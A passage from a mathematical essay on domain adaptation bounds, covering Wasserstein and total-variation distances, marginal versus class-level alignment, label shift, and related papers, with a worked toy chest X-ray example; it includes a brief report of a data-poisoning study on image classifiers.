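WDGRL clearly beat DANN on the images, but its lead over the best other method was less than one point on each collection. These results are accuracies, not values of the bound, so they support the training method but provide little evidence about whether the theorem is tight.

### The claim that W1 is tighter than total variation

Redko and colleagues conclude that W1 leads to tighter bounds than total variation, because

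W1(S, T) ≤ D · TV(S, T),

where TV is total variation and D is the diameter of the space, the largest distance between any two points in it. The inequality is easy to prove. Leave the mass that the two distributions share where it is, and move only the rest, which amounts to TV. No part of it travels further than D.

The argument requires a bounded space. Suppose the features normally lie near 0, but a fault in the second hospital's software sets them to 1,000 for 1 percent of images. Total variation is then about 0.01, but W1 is about 10.

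Even in a bounded space, comparing the two bounds requires the Lipschitz constant K. A total-variation bound only has to add TV, because the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 changes by at most TV from one domain to the other. The Wasserstein bound adds 2K · W1, and the inequality W1 ≤ D · TV guarantees only that this term is at most 2KD · TV. If some model in H gives a score of 0 at one point and 1 at another, K is at least 1/D, so 2KD is at least 2. For any such class, the inequality cannot show that the Wasserstein bound is tighter.

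The Wasserstein bound can still be much tighter in particular cases. In the earlier example, source and target points alternate along a line. If neighbours are 0.001 apart, total variation is still 1, but W1 is 0.001, so the distance term is only 0.01 for K = 5. If the two domains have opposite labels, λ* becomes large instead, as with the HΔH-divergence. A score with K = 5 can change by only 0.005 between neighbours, so λ* is then at least 0.995.

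### A target inside the source

The opposite case is a target that covers only an easy part of the source. Suppose the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 above 0.5 and label 0 below, and the target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, where every label is 1. A score that rises linearly from 0 at 0.4 to 1 at 0.6 has K = 5. Its source error is 0.05, all from inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, so its target error is 0.

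The optimal coupling compresses the source into the interval from 0.9 to 1 without changing the order of the points. All mass moves to the right, so W1 is the difference between the two means, 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. The distance term is 2 × 5 × 0.45 = 4.5, and the full bound is 4.6, though the error can be at most 1.

In the table, H contains all scores with a slope of at most K. Every score shown has a target error of 0.

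| Score rises between | K | Source error | 2K · W1 | λ* | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.125 | 0.2 | 1.525 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 50 | 0.005 | 45 | 0.005 | 45.01 |

The bound gets worse as the score fits the source better, and no other value of K brings it below 1. K comes from the steepest part of the score, around 0.5, although the target has no data there. In this example, h is also as good as h*, so the true difference that the distance term replaces is zero.

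The total variation between these domains is 0.9. W1 is half of that, which is consistent with the inequality of Redko and colleagues. But for K = 5, the total-variation bound is 0.05 + 0.9 + 0.05 = 1.0, far below the Wasserstein bound of 4.6. With the discrepancy distance, which is about 0.86 for this class, the bound is about 0.96.

Some of this looseness is unavoidable for any distance that ignores labels. If the inputs and the class with K = 5 stay the same but the labels are 1 only above 0.9, the model that always outputs 0 has a source error of 0.1 and a target error of 1, while λ* is about 0.09. The inequality then holds only if the distance term is at least 0.8. Because the inputs have not changed, a distance computed from inputs alone must also be at least 0.8 in the original example. A better distance could therefore lower the original bound from 4.6 to about 0.9, but not close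 to the true error of 0.

### Ratios of errors instead of distances

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, argue that such distances misjudge how well models transfer. An additive bound suggests that target error cannot fall below the distance between the domains, however many source examples there are. They instead compare the excess errors of a model, meaning its error minus the lowest error that any model in the class reaches on the same domain. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

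(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C · (excess source error), for every model in H.

If ρ = 1, the target error approaches its lowest value as fast as the source error does, up to the factor C. In one of their examples, H contains thresholds on a line, the source is uniform between 0 and 2, the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the labels change at 0.5. The excess target error is at most twice the excess source error. Yet a distance of the Ben-David kind equals ¼, which would wrongly suggest that the error stops falling there.

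The same calculation works for a target between 0.9 and 1. If the labels change at 0.5, a threshold classifier's target error is at most twice its source error, and it is zero until the source error passes 0.4. If the labels change at 0.9, the target error can be up to 10 times the source error. Labelled source data can be used to distinguish the two cases, but W1 does not depend on the labels.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also object that W1 and similar distances are symmetric, although transfer often works better in one direction than the other. If we swap the two domains in the worked example, the source covers only 0.9 to 1, and a model that always outputs 1 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 0.5. W1 is 0.45 both before and after the swap.

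In their example of asymmetry, the source has few inputs near the point where the labels change, while the target has the usual proportion there. With ρ = 2, an excess source error of 0.0001 can leave an excess target error on the order of 0.01. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) uses the exponent to compare sample sizes, with n source examples worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. For ρ = 2, 10,000 labelled source images would help about as much as 100 labelled target images.

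This analysis assumes that the best source model is also a best target model, which the second hospital cannot check without labels. The transfer exponent therefore explains why W1 can be too pessimistic, but it does not give the hospital an error bound it can compute.

### The cost of estimating W1 from samples

The bound contains the distance between the true distributions, but the hospitals have only samples. Even two samples from the same distribution lie some distance apart, and in high dimensions that distance shrinks very slowly as the samples get larger.

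Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, give a simple reason. If a d-dimensional cube is divided into N equal cells and N points are drawn from it at random, about 37 percent of the cells stay empty when N is large. A fixed share of the mass must then travel a distance proportional to the width of a cell, which is N^(−1/d) times the cube's width. With a million points, a cell is 0.001 of the cube's width in two dimensions and 0.90 of it in 128 dimensions.

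Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, give matching upper and lower bounds on the average sampling error. For n examples of data that fill d dimensions, with d above 2, the error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d). If the data fill 128 feature dimensions, halving the error takes about 3 × 10^38 times as many examples.

The finite-sample theorem of Redko and colleagues adds a correction that looks harmless. For 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.1, it comes to about 0.04. But the theorem holds only if each sample contains at least N₀ · δ^−(d′+2) examples, where d′ is any number above the dimension d and N₀ is a constant that depends on d′. For 128 features and δ = 0.1, the second factor alone exceeds 10^130. (The theorem uses δ both for the allowed probability of failure and in this condition. In the older result behind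 it, by Bolley, Guillin and Villani, the condition depends on the tolerated error in W1.)

Fournier and Guillin improved considerably on that older result. For distributions with light enough tails and d above 2, they showed that the probability that the W1 error is at least x, for x up to 1, is at most C · exp(−cNx^d), plus a term that matters less here. This holds for every sample size N, so the required sample size is on the order of x^−d. In the example, this lowers the required sample size from 10^130 to 10^128, which is still impractical.

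A valid upper bound on W1 needs far less data. W1 between the true distributions equals the difference between the true averages of some 1-Lipschitz function f. Because f does not depend on the samples, its average over n examples from each domain is close to its true average in any number of dimensions. W1 between the samples is at least the difference between the two sample averages of f. In a space with diameter 1, the true W1 therefore exceeds the sample W1 by more than √(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, that margin is 0.015.

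High-dimensional features instead make the sample distance too large, which loosens the bound without invalidating it, provided that the hospital computes that distance exactly or from a coupling. The overestimate is easy to miss because a hospital that repeats the measurement with fresh images will get nearly the same inflated number. Weed and Bach proved that, in any dimension, the distance between a sample and its distribution rarely rises far above its average. For 10,000 examples, the chance that it exceeds the average by more than 0.011 is at most 10 percent. The same argument shows that the distance rarely falls far below its average, and it also applies to the distance between two samples.

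Sampling error can be smaller on real data than in these worst cases. Weed and Bach showed that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of features. If 128 features vary only along a five-dimensional surface, the rate is about n^(−1/5), and an error of 0.1 requires on the order of 10^5 examples, ignoring constants. Tight clusters also reduce the error. In a space with diameter 1, data in m small clusters have an average sampling error of at most 12√(m/n), up to a sample size that depends on how small the clusters are. With ten clusters, this bound guarantees an average error of at most 0.1 from 144,000 examples if each cluster has a radius of at most about 0.004.

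The Lipschitz constant multiplies these errors too. With K = 5, an error of 0.1 in W1 changes the bound by 1, which is the whole range of the model's possible error. To get the bound to within 0.1, the hospital must estimate W1 to within 0.01. On the five-dimensional surface, this raises the required sample size from on the order of 10^5 to on the order of 10^10.

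## Why aligned distributions can still give a high target error

DANN and WDGRL both train a representation to make the source and target feature distributions similar. This is called marginal alignment, and it ignores the labels. A network can therefore reach perfect marginal alignment and zero source error but still get every target example wrong.

### Two domains with swapped labels

Zhao and colleagues show this with one-dimensional inputs. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −1/2 and label 1 above it. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 at or above it. A rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 everywhere else is correct on both domains.

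Their representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so the HΔH-divergence, W1 and every other distance between them are zero. But the labels now conflict. A feature above ½ has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and below ½ it is the other way round. Whatever a classifier predicts for a feature, it is right on one domain and wrong on the other, so

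ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1, for every h that uses this representation.

Training that reduces the source error to 0 therefore raises the target error to 1. The Ben-David bound holds throughout. In the table, H contains the rules that predict 1 inside some interval, and h is a rule with no source errors.

| Inputs to the classifier | Source error | ½ d_HΔH | λ* | Bound | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
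| Raw inputs, best rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Aligned features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is 1 in both rows because alignment lowers the measurable distance from 1 to 0 but raises the hidden λ* from 0 to 1. The target error also rises from 0 to 1.

Skipping alignment would have been safer. An interval rule that fits the raw source data perfectly has to start at −½ and end at 0 or later, and its target error is at most ½ wherever it ends.

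A different representation would have worked. Suppose the engineer adds 1 to the source inputs as before but mirrors the target, so that x becomes 2 − x. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1, but the labels now agree, and a threshold at ½ is right on both domains. The shifted and the mirrored representation have the same source error and the same distance of zero, so nothing in the training objective favours the good one. (A distance computed separately for each class would tell them apart, but it needs target labels.)

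### A bound that compares the labelling functions

Zhao and colleagues propose a bound without λ*. Write f_S(x) for the true label of x in the source and f_T(x) for its true label in the target. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}.

For binary classifiers, d equals ½ d_HΔH. The last term is the average difference between the two labelling functions, over source inputs or target inputs, whichever is smaller. It is 0 under covariate shift and 1 for the shifted representation above. This term makes the conditions for success clearer than λ* does. The source and target features must have similar distributions, and the same feature must have the same label in both domains.

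The theorem is stated for any class H, but its proof applies the distance to pairs such as h and f_T, which works only if the labelling functions belong to H. Otherwise the inequality can fail, as it does for the toy hospital under covariate shift if H contains only "always pneumonia" and "never pneumonia". The last two terms are then zero, so the bound on the target error of "never" is 20 percent, but the true error is 42.5 percent.

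If the labelling functions belong to H, the new bound cannot be tighter than the old one. f_S has no source errors and a target error of E_T|f_S − f_T|, so the best joint error λ* is at most that. λ* is also at most E_S|f_S − f_T|, by the same argument with f_T. Zhao and colleagues overstate λ* in their example of a case where the new bound is tighter, which uses the raw inputs above and rules that predict 0 inside an interval. They put λ* at 1 and their own term at ½, but the rule that predicts 0 only between −1 and −½ has no source errors and a target error of ½, so λ* is also ½.

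Even that ½ depends on how the labeling functions are extended beyond their own domains. No source input lies between 1 and 2, so f_S could take any values there. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1 everywhere above −½. Had they extended both functions with the interval rule that is correct on both domains, the term would have been 0. Had they given each function the opposite of the true labels on the other domain, it would have been 1. When the domains do not overlap, the term reflects this choice rather than any fact about the data.

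### When class proportions differ

In the swapped-label example, half of each domain has label 1. When the class proportions differ between domains, perfect alignment forces errors even without swapped labels.

Suppose 70 percent of source examples and 30 percent of target examples have label 1. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier predicts label 1 equally often in both, say for a share p of examples. A classifier that predicts 1 for a share p, when the true share is 0.7, must be wrong on at least |0.7 − p| of the examples. Therefore

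ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ |0.7 − p| + |0.3 − p| ≥ 0.4.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this result for two groups of people instead of two domains. In that setting, equal prediction rates are a fairness criterion called demographic parity. Any p between 0.3 and 0.7 can achieve the minimum combined error of 0.4, but training on source labels does not split that error evenly between the domains. Zero source error requires p = 0.7, which makes the target error at least 0.4.

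If the alignment is imperfect, the two prediction rates can differ by at most the total variation between the feature distributions, so the floor drops by that amount. For example, a total variation of 0.1 lowers the floor from 0.4 to 0.3.

Aligning features can lead to large errors on real X-rays. Pneumonia appears in 34.2 percent of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2 percent at the NIH, so with perfectly aligned features, the error rates at the two sites would add up to at least 33 percentage points. For a program that never reports pneumonia, they add up to 35.4 points.

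Zhao and colleagues had earlier published a weaker floor that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is a measure between 0 and 1 of how far two distributions lie from their own average. With d_JS for its square root, Y for the labels and Z for the features,

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²,

provided that the labels are at least as far apart as the features. For class shares of 70/30 and 30/70, the divergence between the labels is 0.119 and its square root is 0.345. With aligned features the floor is ½ × 0.119, or about 0.06, compared with 0.4 from the direct argument.

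Nearly all of this gap comes from the inequality d_JS ≤ √ε, which the proof uses to link a classifier's error to the distance between its predicted and true class shares. Suppose the classifier predicts label 1 half of the time and has an error of 0.2 on each domain. The Jensen–Shannon distance between shares of 70/30 and 50/50 is 0.17, but the inequality only bounds it by √0.2, which is about 0.45. The direct argument needs no square root because it subtracts one share from the other, and that difference never exceeds the error. The ratio between the two floors grows as the shift gets smaller. With shares of 55/45 and 45/55, the direct floor is 0.1 and the Jensen–Shannon floor is 0.004.

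*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses the weaker lower bound to conclude that algorithms of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. That is fair for the X-ray collections, but the bound only guarantees an error as large as the difference in class shares, and many users could accept a difference of one or two percentage points. Giving each domain its own feature map does not avoid this error, because the argument only requires the features to have the same distribution across domains.

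*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) also argues that invariant features are insufficient, and combines them with a reweighted source. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) applies the lower bound on error to networks that count objects in images. If one domain has denser scenes, alignment should preserve that difference because it affects the counts the network has to predict.

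Both lower bounds are zero in the swapped-label example, even though the errors add up to 1. Equal class shares are therefore necessary for zero error under perfect alignment, but not sufficient.

### Target accuracy during training

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on pairs of digit collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), USPS (digits from American mail) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The digits occur in different proportions in the three collections. On all four pairs tested, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. An engineer without target labels would see only the source accuracy and would not know when to stop training.

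The decline fits the theory but could have other causes, such as overfitting to the source. Zhao and colleagues therefore made the class proportions more unequal. They removed 70 percent of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, which cut their combined share from about 50 to 23 percent, and adapted to the full USPS collection. In a second test, they kept only zeros and ones in both collections and removed 70 percent of the zeros from MNIST. The decline became stronger in both tests.

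Two other groups came closer to isolating the cause. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* used MNIST as both source and target, and removed more and more digit classes from the target only. A network trained on the source alone should do well here, because the source covers everything in the target, but DANN got steadily worse as the class proportions in the source and target moved apart.

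Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, also tested whether matching the class proportions restores accuracy. Their source was MNIST and their target was MNIST-M, which contains the same digits on top of colour photographs. DANN's target accuracy fell when they skewed the class proportions in the target, for instance by sampling nines at fifteen times the rate of zeros, and recovered when they skewed the source in the same way. This is good evidence that the mismatch in proportions caused the loss. The correction isn't usable as it stands, because they took the true proportions from the target labels.

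### Information that the representation discards

The shifted representation fails because it maps inputs with different labels to the same feature. The source input −0.75 has label 0 and the target input 1.25 has label 1, but the representation maps both to 0.25. A representation that merges inputs is non-invertible, meaning the feature does not determine the input. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* traces the failure of marginal alignment to this loss of information.

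When a representation discards information, covariate shift can hold for the inputs but fail for the features. Suppose that at both a source and a target hospital, 90 percent of dense shadows and 10 percent of faint shadows come from pneumonia. Dense shadows make up 80 percent of all shadows at the source but only 20 percent at the target. A representation that records only "shadow" or "clear" merges the two kinds, so the share of shadows that come from pneumonia is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent at the source and 26 percent at the target. If shadows are equally common at both hospitals, the features are perfectly aligned, but the rule "shadow means pneumonia" is wrong on 26 percent of shadows at the source and 74 percent at the target. A network that kept dense and faint shadows apart could be wrong on only 10 percent at both.

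λ* can rise during training because a fixed representation leaves only a subset of the models in H. Restricting the class in this way cannot increase the divergence or reduce λ*.

The same paper proves a bound with three terms: the source error reweighted by how common each feature is in the target, a penalty for target features that are rare in the source, and an excess information loss. The excess information loss is the target error caused by a feature meaning something different in the two domains. For the merged shadows, it is 74 − 26 = 48 points. It is zero if the representation is invertible, or if the discarded information matters equally in both domains. But an invertible representation cannot make the domains overlap more than the raw inputs do, which defeats much of the purpose of alignment. One compromise is to train the network to reconstruct its input from the features, so that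 it discards less information. Measuring the excess information loss still requires target labels.

In one of the paper's examples, the representation simply keeps one coordinate of the input and drops the other. Inputs lie in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Source inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target inputs fill the other two. Either coordinate predicts the source labels perfectly, because source inputs in the upper half are always on the left, and either has the same distribution in both domains. But the target error is 0 if the representation keeps the vertical coordinate and 1 if it keeps the horizontal one.

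### A lower bound on the target error

A large upper bound does not prove that a model will fail, as the raw inputs in the first table show. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, therefore bound the target error from below. Let g_S(z) and g_T(z) be the average label of the inputs that the representation sends to z, in the source and in the target. Then

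ε_T(h) ≥ max{E_S|g_S − g_T|, E_T|g_S − g_T|} − ε_S(h) − D(S, T),

where D is the integral of the absolute difference between the two feature densities, or twice the total variation. For the shifted representation this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which is exactly the target error.

Combined with the matching upper bound, this means the target error is within ε_S(h) + D(S, T) of the label mismatch. If training drives both of these measurable terms to zero, the target error equals the mismatch, which could still be 0 or 1.

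Mehra and colleagues then tested how easily real methods end up with the wrong match. They added mislabelled images, numbering 10 percent of the target set, to the source training data. When these images came from the source domain, target accuracy usually fell only slightly, because the many correctly labelled source images outweighed them. When they came from the target domain, target accuracy on most digit pairs fell to nearly zero. When DANN adapted from MNIST to MNIST-M, its target accuracy was 76 percent with clean data, 70 percent with mislabelled source images and 0.5 percent with mislabelled target images.

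Random guessing among ten digits is right 10 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 0.5 percent means the network consistently matched target classes to the wrong source classes. To fit the false labels, training moves the mislabelled target images towards the wrong source class, and alignment then moves the other target images the same way. Accuracy fell less for networks that started from features pretrained on a large image collection, but in most cases it still dropped by 20 points or more on photographs of office objects.

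These attacks show that ordinary networks can represent a wrong match and that the alignment objective does little to prevent one, but they do not show that clean data lead to such failures.

### When marginal alignment succeeds

With clean data, alignment often helps. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, earlier networks trained only on MNIST reached more than 55 percent accuracy on MNIST-M, and alignment with unlabelled target images raised this above 80 percent. Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on an exact formula. For the best source predictor on a given representation, the target loss is the source loss plus two terms. One comes from the change in how common each feature is, and the other from the change in what each feature means. DANN penalises only the first change, so it succeeds if removing that change also happens to remove the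 second.

They illustrate this with a variation on the square. The source stays the same, but every target input now lies on the vertical line through the centre. The horizontal coordinate is always zero in the target but spread out in the source, so only the vertical coordinate still aligns, and it gives the right labels. Wu and colleagues argue that MNIST-M works the same way. Its images differ from MNIST's only in their backgrounds, so the digit's shape is the only useful signal the two collections share, and a representation that aligns them must be based on it.

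The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a representation can use the shape of the digit and still match the threes of one collection with the fives of the other. Each digit makes up about a tenth of both collections, so any of the 3,628,800 ways of pairing the digits would align the features almost perfectly. Only one pairing is right, and the poisoned networks learned wrong ones on these same two collections. Success must therefore also depend on which representations the network can easily learn. A network that processes both collections with the same filters will tend to produce similar features for a three on any background.

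Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2019), in *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations*, include this dependence in the bound. They add a term for how much the rate of disagreement between two networks can differ between the two domains, when the networks share a predictor but have different encoders (the part that computes the representation). With a threshold at ½, the shifted and mirrored encoders never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so the added term is 1. Computing this term requires no labels, so one can in principle detect without them that alignment has not determined how to label the target. If the class contains only one of these encoders, the added term is 0. The whole bound is then 0 for the mirrored encoder, but for the shifted one the part that requires target labels rises to 1. Restricting the class of encoders therefore helps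 only if a good encoder remains in it.

*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) recommends using the simplest encoder that can still align the domains. It tests the effect of depth on product reviews, object photographs and digits. Adding layers to DANN's encoder first lowered the target error and then raised it. With too many layers, the error was 19.8 percent above its lowest value from MNIST to MNIST-M, and 8.8 percent above it from SVHN to MNIST. Adding layers to the predictor had much less effect, and extra encoder layers also had much less effect on the error on the source digits. These results fit the idea that a very flexible encoder has more ways to align the wrong classes.

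Marginal alignment is thus sufficient under two conditions. First, the encoder class must contain a representation that aligns the features and lets one predictor classify both domains correctly, which is impossible if the domains have different class proportions. Second, all networks in the class that align the features and make no source errors must give the same predictions on the target. Engineers can partly check the second condition without target labels by training several such networks and comparing their target predictions. If two networks disagree on an image, at least one is wrong, but networks that all agree may still share a mistake, which only target labels or knowledge of the domains can rule out.

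## The bound split by class or subgroup

In the swapped-label example, measuring the distance within each class distinguishes the shifted representation from the mirrored one. It also gives a bound without λ*, although computing the class distances requires target labels.

### Deriving the bound for classes

Let w_T^k be the share of target examples in class k, and let P_S^k and P_T^k be the feature distributions of that class in the source and target domains. As in the theorem of Shen and colleagues, the model f is K-Lipschitz and outputs a score between 0 and 1, and its error is the absolute difference between score and label. Its average errors on the source and target examples of class k are ε_S^k(f) and ε_T^k(f).

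1. The target error is the weighted average of the errors on the classes, ε_T(f) = Σ w_T^k ε_T^k(f). This is an identity, so it loses nothing.
2. Within a class the label is constant. The error at x is f(x) if the label is 0 and 1 − f(x) if it is 1, so it is K-Lipschitz either way. By the second definition of W1, ε_T^k(f) ≤ ε_S^k(f) + K · W1(P_S^k, P_T^k).
3. Substituting this into the first line gives

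ε_T(f) ≤ Σ w_T^k ε_S^k(f) + K Σ w_T^k W1(P_S^k, P_T^k).

The marginal proof compared f with the best joint model h*, which introduced λ*. It also gave a factor of 2K, because f and h* can change in opposite directions. The proof here compares f with a constant, so the factor is K and there is no λ*. This proof also doesn't require the features to determine the label. If two patients have identical images but only one has pneumonia, they belong to different classes. With more than two classes, the same proof works for the probability that the model gives to the true class.

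In the swapped-label example, the shifted features are uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, and the score f(x) = x has a source error of 0.25 and a target error of 0.75. Class 1 fills the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target, so it moves a distance of 0.5, and class 0 moves equally far in the other direction. The class-level bound is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which equals the target error. The marginal bound is 0.25 + 0 + 1 = 1.25, since W1 is 0 and λ* is 1. With the mirrored representation, both class distances are 0 and the class-level bound is 0.25, which equals the target error for that representation.

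The bound is exact here because the score changes at its maximum rate everywhere and all movement raises the error. A score that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0.4 to 0.6 has K = 5. Its target error on the shifted features is 0.95, but its class-level bound is 0.05 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.55.

### The toy hospital again

The table shows both Wasserstein bounds for the three targets in the toy hospital example, where clear images score 0 and images with shadows score 1.

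| Target | True error | Marginal bound | Class-level bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 12.5% | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| Label shift | 14% | 90% | 14% |
| Conditional shift | 32.5% | 108.5% | 36.5% |

Under label shift, each class has the same input distribution at both hospitals, so the distances are zero and the bound is the source error reweighted to the new class shares. The hospital computed this same estimate earlier under the same assumption.

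Under covariate shift, 42.5 percent of target patients have pneumonia. The score is wrong for 20 percent of source patients with pneumonia and 5 percent of the others, which gives a reweighted source error of 11.4 percent. Shadows become more common in both classes, rising from 80 to 94.1 percent of patients with pneumonia and from 5 to 17.4 percent of the others. Weighted by class share, these changes add 13.1 points to the bound. But more shadows among patients with pneumonia means fewer missed cases, so 6 of those points should be subtracted. The bound adds them because W1 measures how far a class moves, not whether the movement raises or lowers the error. This accounts for the entire 12-point gap between the bound and the true error.

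The class distances also reflect the shift that the hospital could not detect from its images, where only 80 of the 200 patients with a shadow have pneumonia. The true error there was 16 percent, and the marginal bound exceeded it only because of λ*. The reweighted source error is 6.8 percent and the class distances add 9.2 points, so the class-level bound is exactly 16 percent. The distances now account for the change that λ* covered in the marginal bound, but the hospital still needs diagnoses from the target to measure it.

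In *Aggregating From Multiple Target-Shifted Sources*, Shui, Li and colleagues (2021) proved the same bound for more general losses. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the score, the factor K becomes LK. They describe the problem as unsolvable in general without target labels, so their main analysis assumes a small labelled target sample.

Their finite-sample version also shows what reweighting costs. For a single source with N labelled examples and a loss of at most 1, one of its terms is

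r · √(log(1/δ) / (2N)),

where r is the largest ratio of a class's target share to its source share, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ. Going from Mount Sinai to the NIH (34.2 and 1.2 percent pneumonia), r is 1.5. With 10,000 source images and 95 percent confidence the term is 0.02. In the opposite direction r is 28.5 and the term is 0.42, because the few source images with pneumonia have to stand for a third of the target.

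*Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (2021) gives a different version of the bound, which adds up the class distances without weighting them by class share. With ten equally common classes, that sum is ten times as large as the weighted one. This version also keeps the factor of 2 from Shen and colleagues' theorem and adds a marginal distance.

### Subgroups that are not classes

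A hospital might instead divide its images by type of scanner, by the patient's age or by clusters in the feature space. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptation via Rebalanced Sub-domain Alignment*, state a bound for any division of the two domains into matching subgroups:

ε_T(f) ≤ Σ w_T^k ε_S^k(f) + Σ w_T^k W1(P_S^k, P_T^k) + Σ w_T^k λ_k*.

Here λ_k* is the best joint error on subgroup k, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in H reaches on that subgroup alone. The proof applies the marginal bound to each subgroup and averages the results with the target weights.

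The bound has no Lipschitz constant because Liu and colleagues assume that the models' constant and the true labelling functions' constant add up to at most 1. If both constants are finite, stretching the features can bring their sum down to 1. But a labelling function that jumps from 0 to 1, as in the swapped-label example, has no finite constant.

The distance term is also too small by up to a factor of 2. Suppose the source is a single point at 0, where half of the patients have pneumonia, and the target is a single point at 0.5, where 80 percent do. Let the two labelling functions be constant at these rates, and let H contain all scores with a slope of at most 1. The score f(x) = 0.5 − x matches the source but is off by 0.8 on the target. Another score in H matches both points, so λ* is 0 and the stated bound is 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which is below the actual error of 0.8. Multiplying the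 distance by 2K = 2, as Shen and colleagues do, raises the bound to 1. The same correction applies to the marginal and subgroup versions, so it does not change which has the smaller distance.

If the subgroups are classes and H contains the constant models, every λ_k* is zero, because a model that always predicts pneumonia makes no errors on patients with pneumonia. If the subgroups are defined by the inputs, a hospital can measure their target weights and distances without labels, but λ_k* can be nonzero again. In the swapped-label example, the shifted features can be split into a lower and an upper half. Each half has the same weight and distribution in both domains, so the distances are zero, but the labels in each half conflict, so both λ_k* equal 1. For f(x) = x, the bound is 1.25, the same as without subgroups.

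### When splitting reduces the distance

Suppose each subgroup has the same share w^k in both domains. Take the cheapest coupling between each source subgroup and its target counterpart, scale it by w^k, and glue the pieces together. The result uses up the whole source and produces the whole target, so it is a coupling of the two domains, and its cost is the subgroup sum. The cheapest coupling of the domains cannot cost more than this one, so

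W1(S, T) ≤ Σ w^k W1(P_S^k, P_T^k).

With equal proportions, splitting can therefore never reduce the distance, and often increases it. In the swapped-label example, the marginal distance is 0 and the class distances average 0.5. The class-level bound is still lower than the marginal bound because it drops the λ* term, which is 1 here.

When the proportions differ, the glued plan no longer starts from the source distribution, and the inequality can reverse. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two narrow clusters in each domain. The source clusters are centred at −1.5 and 1.5 and hold 70 and 30 percent of the examples, while the target clusters are centred at −1.4 and 1.6 and hold 30 and 70 percent. If each cluster is treated as a single point, each source cluster is 0.1 from its target counterpart, so the subgroup sum is 0.10. The marginal distance is 1.30. Moving 40 percent of the mass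 across the gap of 2.9 between −1.4 and 1.5 contributes 1.16 (0.4 × 2.9), and the short movements within each side add 0.14.

Suppose the left cluster has label 0 and the right cluster has label 1, and a score rises linearly from 0 at −1.5 to 1 at 1.5, so K = 1/3. The score's true target error is 1 percent. The class-level bound is 3.3 percent (0 + ⅓ × 0.10), and the marginal bound is 87.7 percent (0 + ⅔ × 1.30 + 0.01).

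Most of this improvement comes from changing the weights. If the engineer reweights the source clusters to 30 and 70 percent, the marginal distance is also 0.10. By the gluing argument, the marginal distance from a source reweighted this way is never larger than the subgroup sum. Beyond the reweighting, the split by class removes λ*.

Reweighting also changes the source error. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of the left cluster and 20 percent of the right, its source error is 6.7 percent, but weighting the clusters by their target shares raises it to 14.3 percent. This reflects a real increase in error, because more of the target data is in the right cluster, where the model is less accurate.

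### The proof that the subgroup sum is almost as small

Liu and colleagues claim that, under certain assumptions, the subgroup sum cannot exceed the marginal distance by much:

Σ w_T^k W1(P_S^k, P_T^k) ≤ W1(S, T) + 4√ε.

Here ε, without a subscript, is an upper limit on the total variance of any subgroup, which is the sum of its features' variances. The proof assumes that each subgroup is normally distributed and that ε is small.

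It works through a distance that lies between the two sides. Delon and Desolneux (2019), in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*, restricted optimal transport to couplings that are themselves mixtures of normal distributions. They proved that this reduces the problem to a small table of how much mass each source subgroup sends to each target subgroup. The size of that table depends only on the number of subgroups, so the method remains practical in high dimensions. Liu and colleagues adapt it from squared to ordinary distances:

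MW1(S, T) = min Σ π_kl · W1(P_S^k, P_T^l),

where π_kl is the mass sent from source subgroup k to target subgroup l, and the minimum runs over all tables with the right totals for each subgroup.

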